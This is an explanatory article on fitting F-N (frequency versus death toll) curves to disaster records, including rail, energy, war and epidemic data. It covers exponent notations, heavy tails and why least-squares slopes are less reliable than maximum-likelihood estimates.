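# Fitting F-N curves to historical disaster records and the problem of heavy tails

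## What an F-N curve shows and what its slope means

An F-N curve plots a death toll, N, on the horizontal axis and F(N), the number of events per year that kill at least N people, on the vertical axis. Safety engineers draw these curves for railways, dams, chemical plants and nuclear reactors, and statisticians draw much the same graph, usually under other names, for earthquakes, epidemics and wars. The graph is useful because disasters vary so much in size that an average over many small accidents and one enormous one describes neither. It is least reliable at its right-hand end, the part people most want to know about, because few events are that large. Much of the argument over F-N curves is about how far anyone can justifiably extend a line fitted to past events, whether to a disaster larger than any on record or to a hazard, such as advanced artificial intelligence, that has no comparable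 record.

### Reading a simple curve

*Risk Curve*, a chapter in a TU Delft engineering textbook, builds an F-N curve from two possible accidents. One kills 10 people and has a probability of 1 in 100 a year. The other kills 100 and has a probability of 1 in 1,000 a year. F(N) is the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least N people. For N from 1 to 10, both accidents count, so F(N) is 0.011, or about one accident in 91 years. For N from 11 to 100, only the larger accident counts, so F(N) drops to 0.001, or about one accident in 1,000 years. Above 100, F(N) is zero.

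The height of the curve at N = 10 is the frequency of accidents that kill at least ten people, including those that kill a hundred. Because each point also counts all the worse accidents, an F-N curve can fall or stay flat from left to right but can never rise, as London Reconnections' *Transport vs other catastrophic risks* points out.

On linear axes, the area under the curve equals the expected deaths per year. In the Delft example this is 0.2. The accident that kills ten people, with a chance of 1 in 100 a year, contributes 0.1, and the one that kills a hundred, with a chance of 1 in 1,000 a year, contributes the other 0.1.

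The Delft textbook uses yearly probabilities where other authors use frequencies. Duzgun keeps the name F-N curve for frequencies and writes "f-N curve" when the vertical axis is an annual probability. The two numbers are nearly equal for rare events but differ for common ones. For example, a country with three fatal train accidents a year has F(1) = 3, while a probability cannot exceed 1.

Counting events with N or more deaths avoids a problem with histograms, which become noisy where events are rare. Newman's *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* demonstrates this with an artificial data set of a million random numbers. Even with that many, each bin at the right-hand end of the histogram holds only a handful of values or none. The cumulative plot needs no bins, so it uses every value exactly and gives a clean line well into the region where the histogram is noisy. The advantage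 is greater still for disaster records, which often contain only a few dozen large events. However, neighbouring points on a cumulative curve share most of their events, so the curve looks smoother than the evidence behind it.

The axes are logarithmic because the values span a wide range. In the Correlates of War project's record of interstate wars, the smallest war has 1,000 battle deaths, by definition, and the largest, the Second World War, has 16,634,907. On an ordinary axis one metre wide, a war of 1,000 deaths would sit six hundredths of a millimetre from the left edge. A logarithmic axis gives each multiplication by ten the same width, so the step from 1,000 to 10,000 is as wide as the step from one million to ten million. The reader loses any feel for the area, because two stretches of curve that look alike may represent very different numbers of deaths.

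### Records, models and limit lines

Three quite different things appear on these same axes, and it is easy to take one for another.

An F-N curve can be a record of past accidents, drawn from a list of accidents, the death toll of each and the number of years the list covers. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's industrial safety regulator, commissioned such curves for the fatal rail, road and air accidents of 1967 to 2001 and published them in *Transport fatal accidents and FN-curves*.

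An F-N curve may also be the output of a risk model. Where large accidents are too rare to count, engineers list the ways a plant could fail, put a probability on each step and add up the results. The nuclear industry calls this probabilistic safety assessment. The resulting curve can extend to death tolls higher than any on record, but it may not be reliable there. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (Sornette, Maillart and Kröger, 2012) compares a model curve for 100 reactors with a database of 99 nuclear incidents and accidents from 1952 to 2009, measuring size in dollars of damage, not deaths. The model curve falls much more steeply at the right-hand end, and its frequencies for events costing more than a billion dollars are too low by a factor of about a hundred. Specialists already suspected that this curve understated extreme events. The comparison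 is rough, since the database mixes many kinds of facility and the model curve dates from the 1970s, but a factor of a hundred is a lot for those differences to explain.

An F-N curve may be impossible to draw without either a record or a model of extreme events. A 1981 report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission compared the risks of natural and man-made hazards and gave frequency curves for most of them. It gave only estimated averages for electricity from nuclear, coal, oil and gas, which had not yet produced catastrophes.

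Finally, a line on an F-N diagram may be a limit that a regulator has set. The diagram was first used to set limits, by the engineer Farmer, whose name it often carries. He plotted the frequency of reactor accidents against the amount of radioactivity released and drew a straight line between low risk and high. According to Mines ParisTech's *L'aube du risque acceptable* (2019), Farmer held that the slope should depend on how much the public would tolerate. Modern limit lines work the same way, with deaths on the horizontal axis. TU Delft's *Safety Standards* defines a limit line by a starting point, a slope and a cut-off, and a calculated F-N curve should stay below it. The 1992 revision of HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988) describes a British example for ports that handle dangerous substances. It passes through 500 deaths at 1 in 5,000 a year and has a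 slope of -1, which puts 50 deaths at 1 in 500 and 5,000 at 1 in 50,000. HSE notes that this slope includes no special adjustment for aversion to large death tolls.

The slope of a limit line is thus a choice that people can dispute, while the slope of a curve fitted to past events is an estimate, possibly wrong, of how quickly events become rarer as the death toll rises. Everything that follows concerns curves fitted to past events.

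### The power law and its three exponents

On log-log axes many such curves look roughly straight over part of their length. A straight line there has the formula

F(N) = C × N^(-a)

where C sets the height of the line and a, the F-N exponent, sets its steepness. A slope of -0.5 means a = 0.5. A distribution with this form is a power law, and its defining property is that multiplying the death toll by ten always divides the frequency by the same number, 10^a. With a = 1 events ten times as deadly are ten times as rare. With a = 2 they are a hundred times as rare, and with a = 0.5 only about three times.

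Few real quantities follow a power law down to their smallest values. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007) therefore defines the power law only above some minimum value, which for death tolls is the fitting threshold, N_min. Among events above the threshold, the share with N or more deaths is (N / N_min)^(-a). *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) fitted a power law to the 51 interstate wars between 1823 and 2003 with at least 7,061 battle deaths and found an exponent equivalent to a = 0.53. With that exponent, the share of wars above the threshold that are at least as deadly as the Second World War is about 0.016, or about one in sixty.

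Clauset's published figure is 1.53 rather than 0.53 because physicists and computer scientists usually describe a power law by its probability density. The density is the idealised form of a histogram, and it shows how likely a war of about a given size is. The F-N curve adds up the density over all larger sizes, which lowers the exponent by exactly 1, so the density exponent equals a + 1. Newman and Clauset write this exponent as alpha. *Fat tailed distributions for deaths in conflicts and disasters* (Chatterjee and Chakrabarti, 2016) calls it nu and reports values of roughly 1.5 to 1.8 for deaths in wars and natural disasters, which correspond to values of a between 0.5 and 0.8.

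Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest observations, uses the tail index, xi, which equals 1/a, instead of a. A larger xi means a flatter curve. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) estimates xi = 1.62 for the deaths in major epidemics since 429 BC, which gives a = 0.62.

Papers use the same letters and names for different quantities. Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, also writes alpha, but uses it for a itself rather than a + 1. *COVID-19* (2020), a statistical study of infection and death rates, calls a the "tail index", while Cirillo and Taleb use that term for 1/a. It therefore cites their work as finding tail indices smaller than 1, although they reported 1.62. Both statements are correct under their own definitions and describe the same flat curve.

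| Source and quantity | Published figure | F-N exponent (a) | Density exponent (a + 1) | Tail index (xi = 1/a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clauset, battle deaths in interstate wars | alpha = 1.53 | 0.53 | 1.53 | 1.89 |
| Chatterjee and Chakrabarti, earthquake deaths | nu = 1.51 | 0.51 | 1.51 | 1.96 |
| Cirillo and Taleb, epidemic deaths | xi = 1.62 | 0.62 | 1.62 | 1.62 |
| Corral, epidemic deaths | alpha = 0.344 | 0.34 | 1.34 | 2.91 |
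| Sornette and colleagues, dollar losses in nuclear events | mu = 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 1.43 |

(The repeated 1.62 in the third row is a coincidence. Near that value, subtracting 1 and taking the reciprocal happen to give the same answer.)

Margins of error need converting as well. Clauset's 1.53 has an error of 0.07 either way, and the error on a is the same, since subtracting 1 only shifts the number. Taking a reciprocal does change the margin. Cirillo and Taleb's standard error of 0.52 puts xi between 1.10 and 2.14, which gives a range for a of 0.47 to 0.91. That range extends further above 0.62 than below it.

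Converting the figures to one notation does not make them directly comparable. The nuclear row is based on dollars, and the two epidemic rows use different thresholds, 33,000 deaths for Corral and about 200,000 for Cirillo and Taleb. The unit matters for wars too. Newman measured them by battle deaths per 10,000 inhabitants of the countries involved and found a density exponent of 1.80, hence a = 0.80, which is much steeper than Clauset's line for absolute numbers.

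### Heavy tails

Human heights cluster around a typical value. Newman gives the tallest and shortest men on record as 272 and 57 centimetres, a ratio of less than five, whereas the largest war in the Correlates of War list is more than 16,000 times the size of the smallest. Clauset imagines that American heights followed a power law with the real average of about 1.7 metres. Some 180 million people would then be 17 centimetres tall, nearly 60,000 would be as tall as the tallest man ever measured, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Anyone measuring these people in random order would record long runs of tiny heights and then a giant who would sharply raise the average, and war deaths follow much the same pattern.

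The general name for such behaviour is a heavy tail, and the usual dividing line is the exponential distribution. Suppose that every further 10,000 deaths halved the frequency of an event. That is an exponential decline, and under it the step from one million deaths to two million would halve the frequency a hundred times over, which for practical purposes abolishes the larger event. A heavy tail falls more slowly than any exponential. Under a power law with a = 0.53, doubling the death toll divides the frequency by about 1.4, and it does so at two million just as it does at twenty thousand. ("Fat tail" is a looser term. Cirillo and Taleb reserve it for tails that approach a power law, while other writers use it for heavy tails in general.)

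The main heavy-tailed alternative to the power law in disaster data is the log-normal, a distribution in which the logarithm of the death toll follows a bell curve. On an F-N diagram, a log-normal bends downward so gently that over a limited range it can look like the straight line of a power law. Corral fitted both curves to the epidemic record and found them very close. With Corral's parameters, going from 100,000 deaths to a million divides the frequency by 2.2 under either one. The power law divides it by 2.2 again at every further tenfold step, while the log-normal divides it by about 3 at the next step, then by 4.4, and by 6.3 between a hundred million deaths and a billion. The two curves diverge at death tolls that almost no epidemics have reached, so the record gives little basis for choosing between them.

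### Why a slope of -1 matters

The most important value of a is 1. *F-N Criterion lines*, a set of engineering lecture slides by Høj, shows that frequency times deaths is the same at every point on a line with a slope of -1. Rarity exactly offsets size there, as it did for the two accidents in the Delft example. Smaller events account for most of the expected deaths when a is above 1, because frequency then falls faster than deaths rise, and the largest events account for most of them when a is below 1. Newman states the same rule for density exponents, where the dividing value is 2. Essentially the whole total lies in the tail when the exponent is below 2.

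The change at a = 1 is gradual. Newman calculates that if wealth follows a power law with a = 1.1, the richer half of the population still owns 94% of it. Below 1, the uncapped formula gives an infinite average, which is impossible for deaths because no event can kill more people than are alive. Capping deaths at the world's population, or lower, keeps the average finite, but the average then depends heavily on the cap.

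Every exponent in the table is below 1. If those estimates are right and the lines stay straight beyond the data, most of the expected deaths from wars, earthquakes and epidemics come from events that are among the largest on record or larger still, where the fewest data points constrain the curve.

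## Assembling the record and drawing the curve, with transport and industrial accidents

Compiling the list of events is most of the work in drawing an F-N curve from past disasters, and it leaves the most room for error. The analyst has to decide what counts as one event, which years to cover and the smallest death toll to include. The analyst then only has to rank the events from the deadliest down, divide each rank by the number of years and plot the results against death toll on logarithmic axes.

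### From a list to a curve

Suppose that in 50 years a region had ten industrial accidents that each killed at least 10 people, with death tolls of 10, 12, 15, 20, 28, 40, 65, 120, 300 and 1,500. One accident killed 1,500 or more, so F(1,500) is 1/50, or 0.02 a year. Two killed 300 or more, so F(300) is 0.04. Each lower death toll adds one more accident to the count, until all ten are included and F(10) is 0.2 a year, or one accident every five years.

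| Deaths (N) | Accidents with N or more deaths | F(N) per year | 95% range for F(N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.0005 to 0.11 |
| 300 | 2 | 0.04 | 0.005 to 0.14 |
| 120 | 3 | 0.06 | 0.01 to 0.18 |
| 65 | 4 | 0.08 | 0.02 to 0.20 |
| 40 | 5 | 0.10 | 0.03 to 0.23 |
| 28 | 6 | 0.12 | 0.04 to 0.26 |
| 20 | 7 | 0.14 | 0.06 to 0.29 |
| 15 | 8 | 0.16 | 0.07 to 0.32 |
| 12 | 9 | 0.18 | 0.08 to 0.34 |
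| 10 | 10 | 0.20 | 0.10 to 0.37 |

The curve falls in steps. No accident on the list killed between 301 and 1,499 people, so F(N) stays at 0.02 across that range. Beyond 1,500 it drops to zero, which a logarithmic axis cannot show, so the line ends there even though larger accidents are possible. The line starts at 10 deaths only because the list does, and accidents with nine deaths may be common.

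The ten accidents killed 2,110 people, an average of 42 a year. One accident caused 71% of the deaths, and without it the average would be 12 a year.

### How uncertain each point is

The ranges in the last column rest on the usual assumption that accidents happen independently and at a steady average rate, so that the number in a fixed period follows a Poisson distribution. In the top row, where the count is one, a true average of 0.025 accidents per 50 years would give a 2.5% chance of seeing at least one, and an average of 5.57 would give a 2.5% chance of seeing no more than one. These two averages are the limits of the conventional 95% interval, which therefore runs from about one accident in 2,000 years to one in nine, a factor of 220. For the bottom row, with ten accidents, the ends of the interval differ by a factor of less than four.

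Even this interval overstates how precisely the last point is known. It is valid for a death toll chosen in advance, such as 1,000. But the last point on an F-N curve is plotted at whatever death toll the deadliest accident had, and its height is always one divided by the length of the record. If accidents with 1,500 deaths happen once in a thousand years, and one fell within these 50 years, the curve would still show a frequency of once in 50 years.

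Andrew Evans (2000), in *Fatal train accidents on Britain's mainline railways*, analysed the accidents of 1967 to 1997. The paper was complete but not yet in print when two trains collided at Ladbroke Grove in London on 5 October 1999. It was by far the worst accident ever to involve modern rolling stock in Britain, and it moved the end of the curve for modern trains from 13 deaths to 31. The collision killed 31 of the 81 people who died in accidents to such trains between 1967 and 2019.

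### What counts as one event

Evans, a transport statistician at Imperial College London, also compiled the curves for 1967 to 2001 that HSE published, and has kept the railway part of the record up to date. *Fatal Train Accidents on Britain's Main Line Railways* (Evans, 2020) has two lists for 1967 to 2019. One covers collisions between trains, derailments and overruns, and the other covers collisions between trains and road vehicles, mostly at level crossings. Neither includes pedestrians struck at crossings. The slopes below come from the simplest method, drawing a straight line from F(1) to F(10).

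| British main line, 1967–2019 | Accidents | Deaths | Accidents with 10 or more deaths | Deadliest | F(1) per year | F(10) per year | a, from F(1) to F(10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train collisions, derailments and overruns | 81 | 321 | 5 | 49 | 1.53 | 0.094 | 1.2 |
| Trains and road vehicles | 196 | 273 | 2 | 11 | 3.70 | 0.038 | 2.0 |
| Both lists together | 277 | 594 | 7 | 49 | 5.23 | 0.132 | 1.6 |

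Collisions between a train and a car have a quite different curve from collisions between two trains. A train that hits a car usually kills the people in the car, rarely more than two or three, while a collision between trains puts hundreds at risk. Combining the two lists gives a slope of 1.6, which describes neither kind of accident, and a reader can't tell from the pooled curve that it is a mixture.

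Some accidents could be classed as either train accidents or road-vehicle collisions. In 2001, a car ran off the M62 motorway onto the railway at Great Heck. A passenger train struck it and then collided with a freight train, killing ten people. Evans counts this as a road-vehicle collision, while the rail industry classes such accidents as derailments in its risk model. Reclassifying this one accident as a train accident would raise F(10) for train accidents by a fifth and halve it for road-vehicle collisions.

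A broader definition makes a larger difference. The Rail Safety and Standards Board, the industry's safety body, counts six main line accidents with ten or more deaths between 1969 and 2009 in its *Annual Safety Performance Report 2009/10* (2010). Evans's list of collisions and derailments has four for the same years. The other two are Great Heck and the 1978 fire in a sleeping car at Taunton, which was neither a collision nor a derailment. The board's count therefore gives a value of F(10) 50% higher than Evans's, even though both compilers were careful and the railway is small and well documented.

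According to the *Annual Safety Performance Report 2009/10*, the six rail accidents were about 13% of all British transport accidents with ten or more deaths in that period. This implies a total of roughly 46, or just over one a year. The rail accidents accounted for only about 7% of the casualties, because the worst accidents happened at sea and in the air. The deadliest was the capsizing of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* in 1987, with 193 deaths. Road and rail accidents count only if they happened in Great Britain, while accidents to British-registered ships and aircraft count anywhere in the world. Terrorist attacks do not count.

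Splitting accidents by cause can be useful. HSE wanted its curves to show separately the accidents that would have been prevented by automatic train protection, which stops trains from passing red signals or going too fast. In Evans's list, the system would have prevented 32 of the 81 train accidents, but only one of the five that killed ten or more people, Ladbroke Grove. The curve for these preventable accidents is therefore based on many accidents at its left-hand end but only one far out on the right, and the case for an expensive safety system may depend heavily on that one accident.

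Merging or splitting events can change both where the curve ends and how high it is at smaller death tolls. Suppose the invented accident with 1,500 deaths was really two explosions at neighbouring plants on the same night, one killing 1,000 people and the other 500. Counting them separately leaves the total number of deaths unchanged, but it ends the curve at 1,000 deaths, doubles F(500) from 0.02 to 0.04 and raises F(10) from 0.20 to 0.22.

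### Missing accidents

A missing accident lowers the curve at its own death toll and at every smaller one. If the compilers of the invented record had overlooked the accidents that killed 12 and 15, F(10) would be 0.16 instead of 0.20, and every value above 15 would be unaffected. In practice, most missing accidents are small. Their absence bends the left-hand end of the curve down, so a straight line fitted to the whole curve will be too flat and will exaggerate the share of large disasters.

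*Size–Frequency Distribution Characteristic of Fatalities Due to Workplace Accidents and Industry Dependency* (2025) shows this in about a decade of Chinese data. The points for coal mining and construction lie along a line from the first one on. Those for hazardous chemicals do so only from the second point and those for transport only from the third, probably because reporting systems miss many minor accidents. The researchers dropped the earlier points before fitting and found exponents of 1.55 for coal mining, 2.15 for transport, 2.16 for hazardous chemicals and 2.92 for construction. They attribute the differences to the physical nature of the accidents. A construction accident is typically a fall or a falling object that kills one person, whereas a gas explosion can kill a whole shift of miners. Exponents for single years range from 1.3 to 1.9 in coal mining and from 2.6 to 3.4 in construction.

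The study counts accidents with more than a given number of deaths, so its exponents should be values of a and need no conversion. There is some reason to check this, because its fitting method is better suited to separate counts at each death toll than to cumulative counts, whose errors are not independent. If the 1.55 for coal were a density exponent, a would be 0.55, which is below the dividing line at 1 instead of above it.

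Spada, Burgherr and Hirschberg, in *Comparative Assessment of Severe Accidents Risk in the Energy Sector*, count 1,214 Chinese coal accidents with five or more deaths between 2000 and 2008, averaging 13 deaths each. A power law between 5 and 200 deaths implies an average of about 12 if a is 1.55 and about 30 if a is 0.55. The higher exponent is clearly the better match, although the datasets cover different years.

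Incomplete reporting can also put a bend in the middle of a curve. Lopes and Machado (2015) found that the death tolls of industrial accidents in early years followed two power laws, one for smaller accidents and another for larger ones, while a single power law fitted recent periods better. Industry may have changed, but it is at least as likely that newspapers and governments in the early years recorded large accidents much more reliably than small ones, which would flatten the lower part of the curve without changing the upper part. We cannot tell from the shape of the curve which explanation is right.

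A high threshold avoids many of these gaps, but it can also leave out most of the harm. The Paul Scherrer Institute, a Swiss research centre, keeps a worldwide database of severe energy accidents, from which Spada and colleagues took their Chinese figures. The database includes any accident that meets at least one of seven criteria, among them five deaths, ten injuries or 200 people evacuated. EM-DAT, the main international disaster database, has a similar rule, with criteria that include ten deaths or a hundred people affected. Under such rules, an accident with two deaths may be listed because it injured fifty people, while thousands of other accidents with two deaths are not. Burgherr and Hirschberg (2005), in *Comparative Assessment of Natural Gas Accident Risks*, therefore restrict their F-N curves to accidents with at least five deaths, for which the records are most complete. But in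 German gas distribution, severe accidents accounted for only about 10 to 20% of deaths and injuries.

Comparisons between records with different thresholds need care. Spada and Burgherr (2023), in *Comparative Accident Risk Assessment of Energy System Technologies for the Energy Transition*, use a threshold of five deaths for coal, oil and gas in OECD countries, which are mostly rich and industrial. For hydropower, wind and other technologies with few severe accidents, they count every accident with at least one death. To make the fatality rates comparable, they multiply the rates for those technologies by the share of accidents that were severe, meaning those with five or more deaths. This makes the rate for hydropower too low. Its 16 accidents killed 116 people, and about seven of them, or 45%, were severe. The other nine killed at most four people each, or 36 in total, so the severe accidents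 caused at least 80 of the 116 deaths, or 69%.

### Falling accident rates and growing traffic

Dividing by the number of years gives an average over the whole record, which may not match the rate in any single year. Britain had 25 fatal train collisions, derailments and overruns between 1967 and 1971 and none between 2008 and 2019. Evans estimates that the rate per train-kilometre fell by 7.4% a year, while traffic grew by about a third. A model with a steady percentage decline fits the data well, unlike one with a constant rate. The estimate for 2019 is 0.17 fatal accidents a year, about a ninth of the whole-record average of 1.53.

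The number of deaths per fatal accident shows no significant trend, so the mean of 3.96 can be used for the whole period. If the distribution of deaths per accident has not changed, the curve for 2019 has the same shape as the pooled curve but is nine times lower. Accidents with ten or more deaths happened about once in 11 years over the whole record, but would happen about once in 90 years at the 2019 rate. With only five such accidents in the record, the assumption of an unchanged distribution is hard to test.

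Evans's estimates are also consistently lower than those of the industry's risk model, which builds its figures from about 130 types of hazardous event. For 2016 the model estimated 2.3 deaths a year in collisions, derailments and overruns, while Evans estimated 0.9. Part of the gap may come from rare, very deadly accidents that the model includes but that have not happened. The record is not enough to tell whether the model is too pessimistic or the railway has been lucky.

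A compiler could instead use only recent years, which avoids having to fit a trend but discards most of the large accidents. Evans, in *Estimating transport fatality risk from past accident data*, compares the two approaches and prefers fitting a trend for trains, where data are scarce, and using recent figures for roads, where data are plentiful. The problem also arises outside Britain. Drawing on another of Evans's analyses, ETSC's *European rail accident rate declined by 80% since 1990* (2021) reports that collisions, derailments and deaths on Europe's railways fell by around 6% a year between 1990 and 2019.

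Growth in an activity can hide improvements in its safety. According to Spada and colleagues, Chinese coal mining had about 136 severe accidents a year in 1994–1999 and 135 a year in 2000–2008, so an F-N curve in accidents per year would show no progress. But output per year had grown 2.6 times, so accidents per unit of energy had fallen by about 60%. This figure is approximate because the completeness of the data also differs between the two periods. Both rates are valid, since accidents per year measure the burden on the country and accidents per unit of energy measure how dangerous the activity is. Researchers who study war face the same choice when they decide whether to scale death tolls by world population.

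The slope of an F-N curve does not show that preventing small accidents will prevent large ones. The Chinese workplace study argues that a substantial cut in small accidents will also reduce large ones because both lie on one line, though the researchers acknowledge that they have only a statistical pattern and not a mechanism. The study's own account of the slopes suggests that small and large accidents can have different causes. If most small construction accidents are falls and most large ones are collapses, better harnesses will prevent the falls but not the collapses. The left-hand end of the curve would drop, the right-hand end would stay where it was, and the slope would become flatter.

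### Chernobyl, Banqiao and the end of the energy curve

The Paul Scherrer Institute's curves for energy accidents usually show frequency per gigawatt-year, the electricity a large power plant produces running continuously for a year. The curves cover the whole chain from mining or drilling to final use. Spada and colleagues give totals for accidents with five or more deaths between 1970 and 2008. They analyse Chinese coal separately because accidents in China were heavily under-reported before 1994.

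| Fuel and region | Accidents | Deaths | Deaths per accident | Accidents per 1,000 gigawatt-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal, OECD | 87 | 2,259 | 26 | 4.6 |
| Coal, non-OECD without China | 162 | 5,788 | 36 | 16 |
| Coal, China 1994–1999 | 818 | 11,302 | 14 | 429 |
| Coal, China 2000–2008 | 1,214 | 15,750 | 13 | 163 |
| Oil, OECD | 181 | 3,430 | 19 | 4.9 |
| Oil, non-OECD | 350 | 19,334 | 55 | 17 |
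| Natural gas, OECD | 109 | 1,258 | 12 | 6.2 |
| Natural gas, non-OECD | 77 | 1,549 | 20 | 5.7 |

No single exponent describes these records. The log-normal and inverse Gaussian distributions, whose F-N curves bend downward, fitted all eight records better than a distribution with a power-law tail, though that comparison covers all accidents with five or more deaths, not just the largest.

Nuclear power and hydropower are harder, because one event in each is so much deadlier than the rest. The Chernobyl reactor accident of 1986 killed about 30 people at once or within months. Estimates of later cancer deaths range from up to 4,000 in the most contaminated areas to about 33,000 across the northern hemisphere over 70 years. The diagram can therefore show the same accident at about 30 deaths or at about a thousand times as many. The deadliest hydropower accident was the failure of the Banqiao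 and Shimantan dams in China during a storm in 1975. It killed about 26,000 people, if both dams count as one event and deaths from the famine and disease that followed are excluded.

Burgherr and Hirschberg deal with this by drawing separate diagrams for OECD countries and the rest of the world, so neither Chernobyl nor Banqiao appears on the OECD diagram. On the non-OECD diagram, nuclear power appears as a single point for the immediate deaths at Chernobyl, with lower and upper bounds for the later deaths. On the OECD diagram, it appears as a smooth curve of later deaths predicted by a risk model of one Swiss plant, Mühleberg, while the curves for coal, oil and gas show immediate deaths in actual accidents.

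The argument for leaving Chernobyl out of a Western curve is that Western countries did not build reactors of its type, and it had no containment structure of the kind they require. Banqiao was an early Chinese dam that also served flood control, so electricity is arguably responsible for only part of the toll. These are serious reasons, since a curve for Swiss power plants should describe the plants Switzerland has. Leaving Banqiao out changes how hydropower ranks against other energy sources outside the OECD.

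Nearly every great disaster looks like a special case afterwards, so a compiler who readily excludes special cases will remove the worst events from the record. Dividing countries by wealth or safety culture does not remove the problem. In 2014 an accident at the Soma coal mine in Turkey, an OECD member, killed 301 people. The OECD coal totals for 1970–2020 in Spada and Burgherr include 26 more severe accidents and 432 more deaths than the totals for 1970–2008. Soma accounts for 70% of those additional deaths and is the deadliest OECD coal accident in the data.

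The choice of what replaces the missing event also matters. Slides in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Consequences of accidents in the energy sector* (2020) include modelled curves for Swiss and French nuclear plants on an axis that runs down to one in a trillion per gigawatt-year. The historical record for OECD coal covers about 19,000 gigawatt-years, so its lowest possible point is around one in 19,000. No conceivable operating record would be long enough to confirm frequencies of one in a billion. Sornette and colleagues found a hundredfold underestimate in an older model curve, which is a reason not to take such modelled frequencies on trust.

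Part of the disagreement comes from plotting points without their 95% ranges. Leaving out a lone extreme event changes the count from one to zero and removes a conspicuous point from the diagram, but the upper end of the range only falls from 5.6 events to 3.7 over the length of the record. A count of zero is still compatible with a frequency well above the one estimated from the single event. The average number of deaths per year is much less stable. In the invented record, leaving out one accident cut it from 42 to 12.

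## Estimating the slope, with earthquakes, storms and floods

The simplest way to measure the slope of an F-N curve is to fit a straight line to its points by least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared vertical distances between the points and the line. For the invented record of ten industrial accidents, least squares on the logarithms gives a = 0.46 with a standard error of 0.005, and the line accounts for 99.9% of the variation in the points. But removing the accident that killed 1,500 people raises the estimate to 0.63, a change of 35 times the standard error.

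### Why the stated error is too small

The usual error formula assumes that the points deviate from the line independently, but points on an F-N curve share events. The accident with 1,500 deaths counts towards all ten points, and the one with 300 deaths counts towards nine, so the ten points hold much less information than ten independent measurements would.

Least squares also weights every point equally, although the last point is based on one accident and the first on ten. The last point affects the slope more than any other because it lies so far to the right.

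Clauset and colleagues tested several methods on artificial data for which they knew the right answer. They generated 10,000 values from a power law with a = 1.5, once as continuous numbers and once as whole numbers, and estimated the exponent in different ways. These are their results, converted to a:

| Method | Continuous data | Whole numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares on a histogram with equal bins | 0.39 ± 0.05 | 0.5 ± 0.1 |
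| Least squares on a histogram with widening bins | 0.19 ± 0.02 | 0.5 ± 0.1 |
| Least squares on ranked points, as on an F-N curve | 1.4869 ± 0.0003 | 1.570 ± 0.006 |
| Maximum likelihood | 1.50 ± 0.02 | 1.49 ± 0.02 |

With continuous data, the estimate from the line through the ranked points is off by only 0.013, which is accurate enough for most purposes but is 44 times the stated error. With whole numbers, such as death tolls, it is off by 0.07, or about 12 times the stated error. The output includes no warning that the actual error is so much larger than the stated one.

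The histogram fits are much worse, since they put a below 1 when the true value is well above 1. An analyst who trusted them would conclude that the largest events dominate the expected deaths, when the smaller ones do. Goldstein, Morris and Yen repeated a similar experiment 50 times in *Problems with Fitting to the Power-Law Distribution* and found similar errors. With a true value of 1.5, straight lines through the raw histograms gave 0.59 on average, and lines through histograms with widening bins gave 0.78. Most bins at the far right are empty and drop off the logarithmic plot, while the few that happen to contain an event stay on it and make large events look more common than they are.

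A close fit is no defence either, since a log-normal can pass for a straight line too.

### Maximum likelihood

Maximum likelihood estimates a from the death tolls themselves, without plotted points. The estimate is the value of a that makes the recorded tolls most probable.

Under a power law that starts at N_min, the probability density at a death toll of N is a × N_min^a / N^(a+1). Multiplying the densities for all n events gives the likelihood. Its logarithm, leaving out terms that do not involve a, is

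n ln(a) − a × Σ ln(N_i / N_min)

where N_i is the death toll of each event in turn and Σ means the sum over all of them. As a increases, n ln(a) rises while the other part falls. The total is greatest when n/a equals the sum, which gives

a = n / Σ ln(N_i / N_min)

The estimate of a is one divided by the average of ln(deaths/threshold) over the events at or above the threshold. An event exactly at the threshold adds nothing to the sum of logarithms, one ten times as deadly adds 2.3, and one a hundred times as deadly adds 4.6. The standard error is approximately a/√n, where n is the number of these events.

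For the ten invented accidents, with a threshold of 10 deaths, the logarithms add up to 16.47, of which the deadliest accident contributes 5.01. The estimate of a is 10/16.47, or 0.61. Its standard error is 0.19, about 40 times the standard error from least squares. Without the deadliest accident, the estimate is 0.79 ± 0.26.

Analysts commonly take two standard errors on either side of the estimate as the plausible range. With all ten accidents, the range is 0.22 to 0.99, so the curve just barely counts as flatter than -1. With nine, the range is 0.26 to 1.31, so the curve could be flatter or steeper than -1. The result therefore depends on one accident in 50 years. It also depends on an approximation, because the two-standard-error rule assumes a symmetrical bell curve. The exact 95% range for ten events is 0.29 to 1.04, which includes 1.

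The formula has two further errors, both minor here compared with the standard error. With ten events, it overestimates the slope by about 11% on average. It also treats death tolls as continuous rather than whole numbers. Clauset and colleagues correct for this by replacing N_min with N_min − ½, which is accurate to about 1% for thresholds of 6 or more. Here it lowers the estimate from 0.61 to 0.59. Correcting for whole numbers is essential at a threshold of 1, where the uncorrected formula estimated a true exponent of 1.5 as 3.46 in their test.

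Their rule of thumb is that a reliable estimate takes about 50 events. Showing that a is below 1 may take many more. If the true value is 0.8, the analyst needs 64 events to bring two standard errors down to 0.2, the gap between a and 1. If the true value is 0.9, the gap is only 0.1 and the analyst needs 324 events.

### Choosing where the line starts

Both methods require a fitting threshold, and the choice matters. If N_min is too low, under-reported small events distort the fit. If it is too high, few events remain and the error grows. The invented record shows the second problem:

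| N_min | Accidents included | a, all accidents | a, without the deadliest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.61 ± 0.19 | 0.79 ± 0.26 |
| 20 | 7 | 0.63 ± 0.24 | 0.89 ± 0.37 |
| 40 | 5 | 0.69 ± 0.31 | 1.11 ± 0.56 |

With a threshold of 40, leaving out the deadliest accident moves the estimate itself, and not just its upper limit, across 1.

Many analysts choose the threshold by eye, at the point where the curve starts to look straight or where the estimate of a stops changing much. Clauset and colleagues recommend a repeatable rule. For each candidate threshold, the analyst fits a and then finds the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, which is the largest vertical gap between the fitted curve and the data when both are expressed as the share of events at or above each death toll. The analyst then chooses the threshold with the smallest distance. For the ten accidents, this threshold is 10 deaths,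 and the distance is 0.08. The gap is largest at 65 deaths, where the fitted curve gives 32% but 40% of the accidents killed at least that many people.

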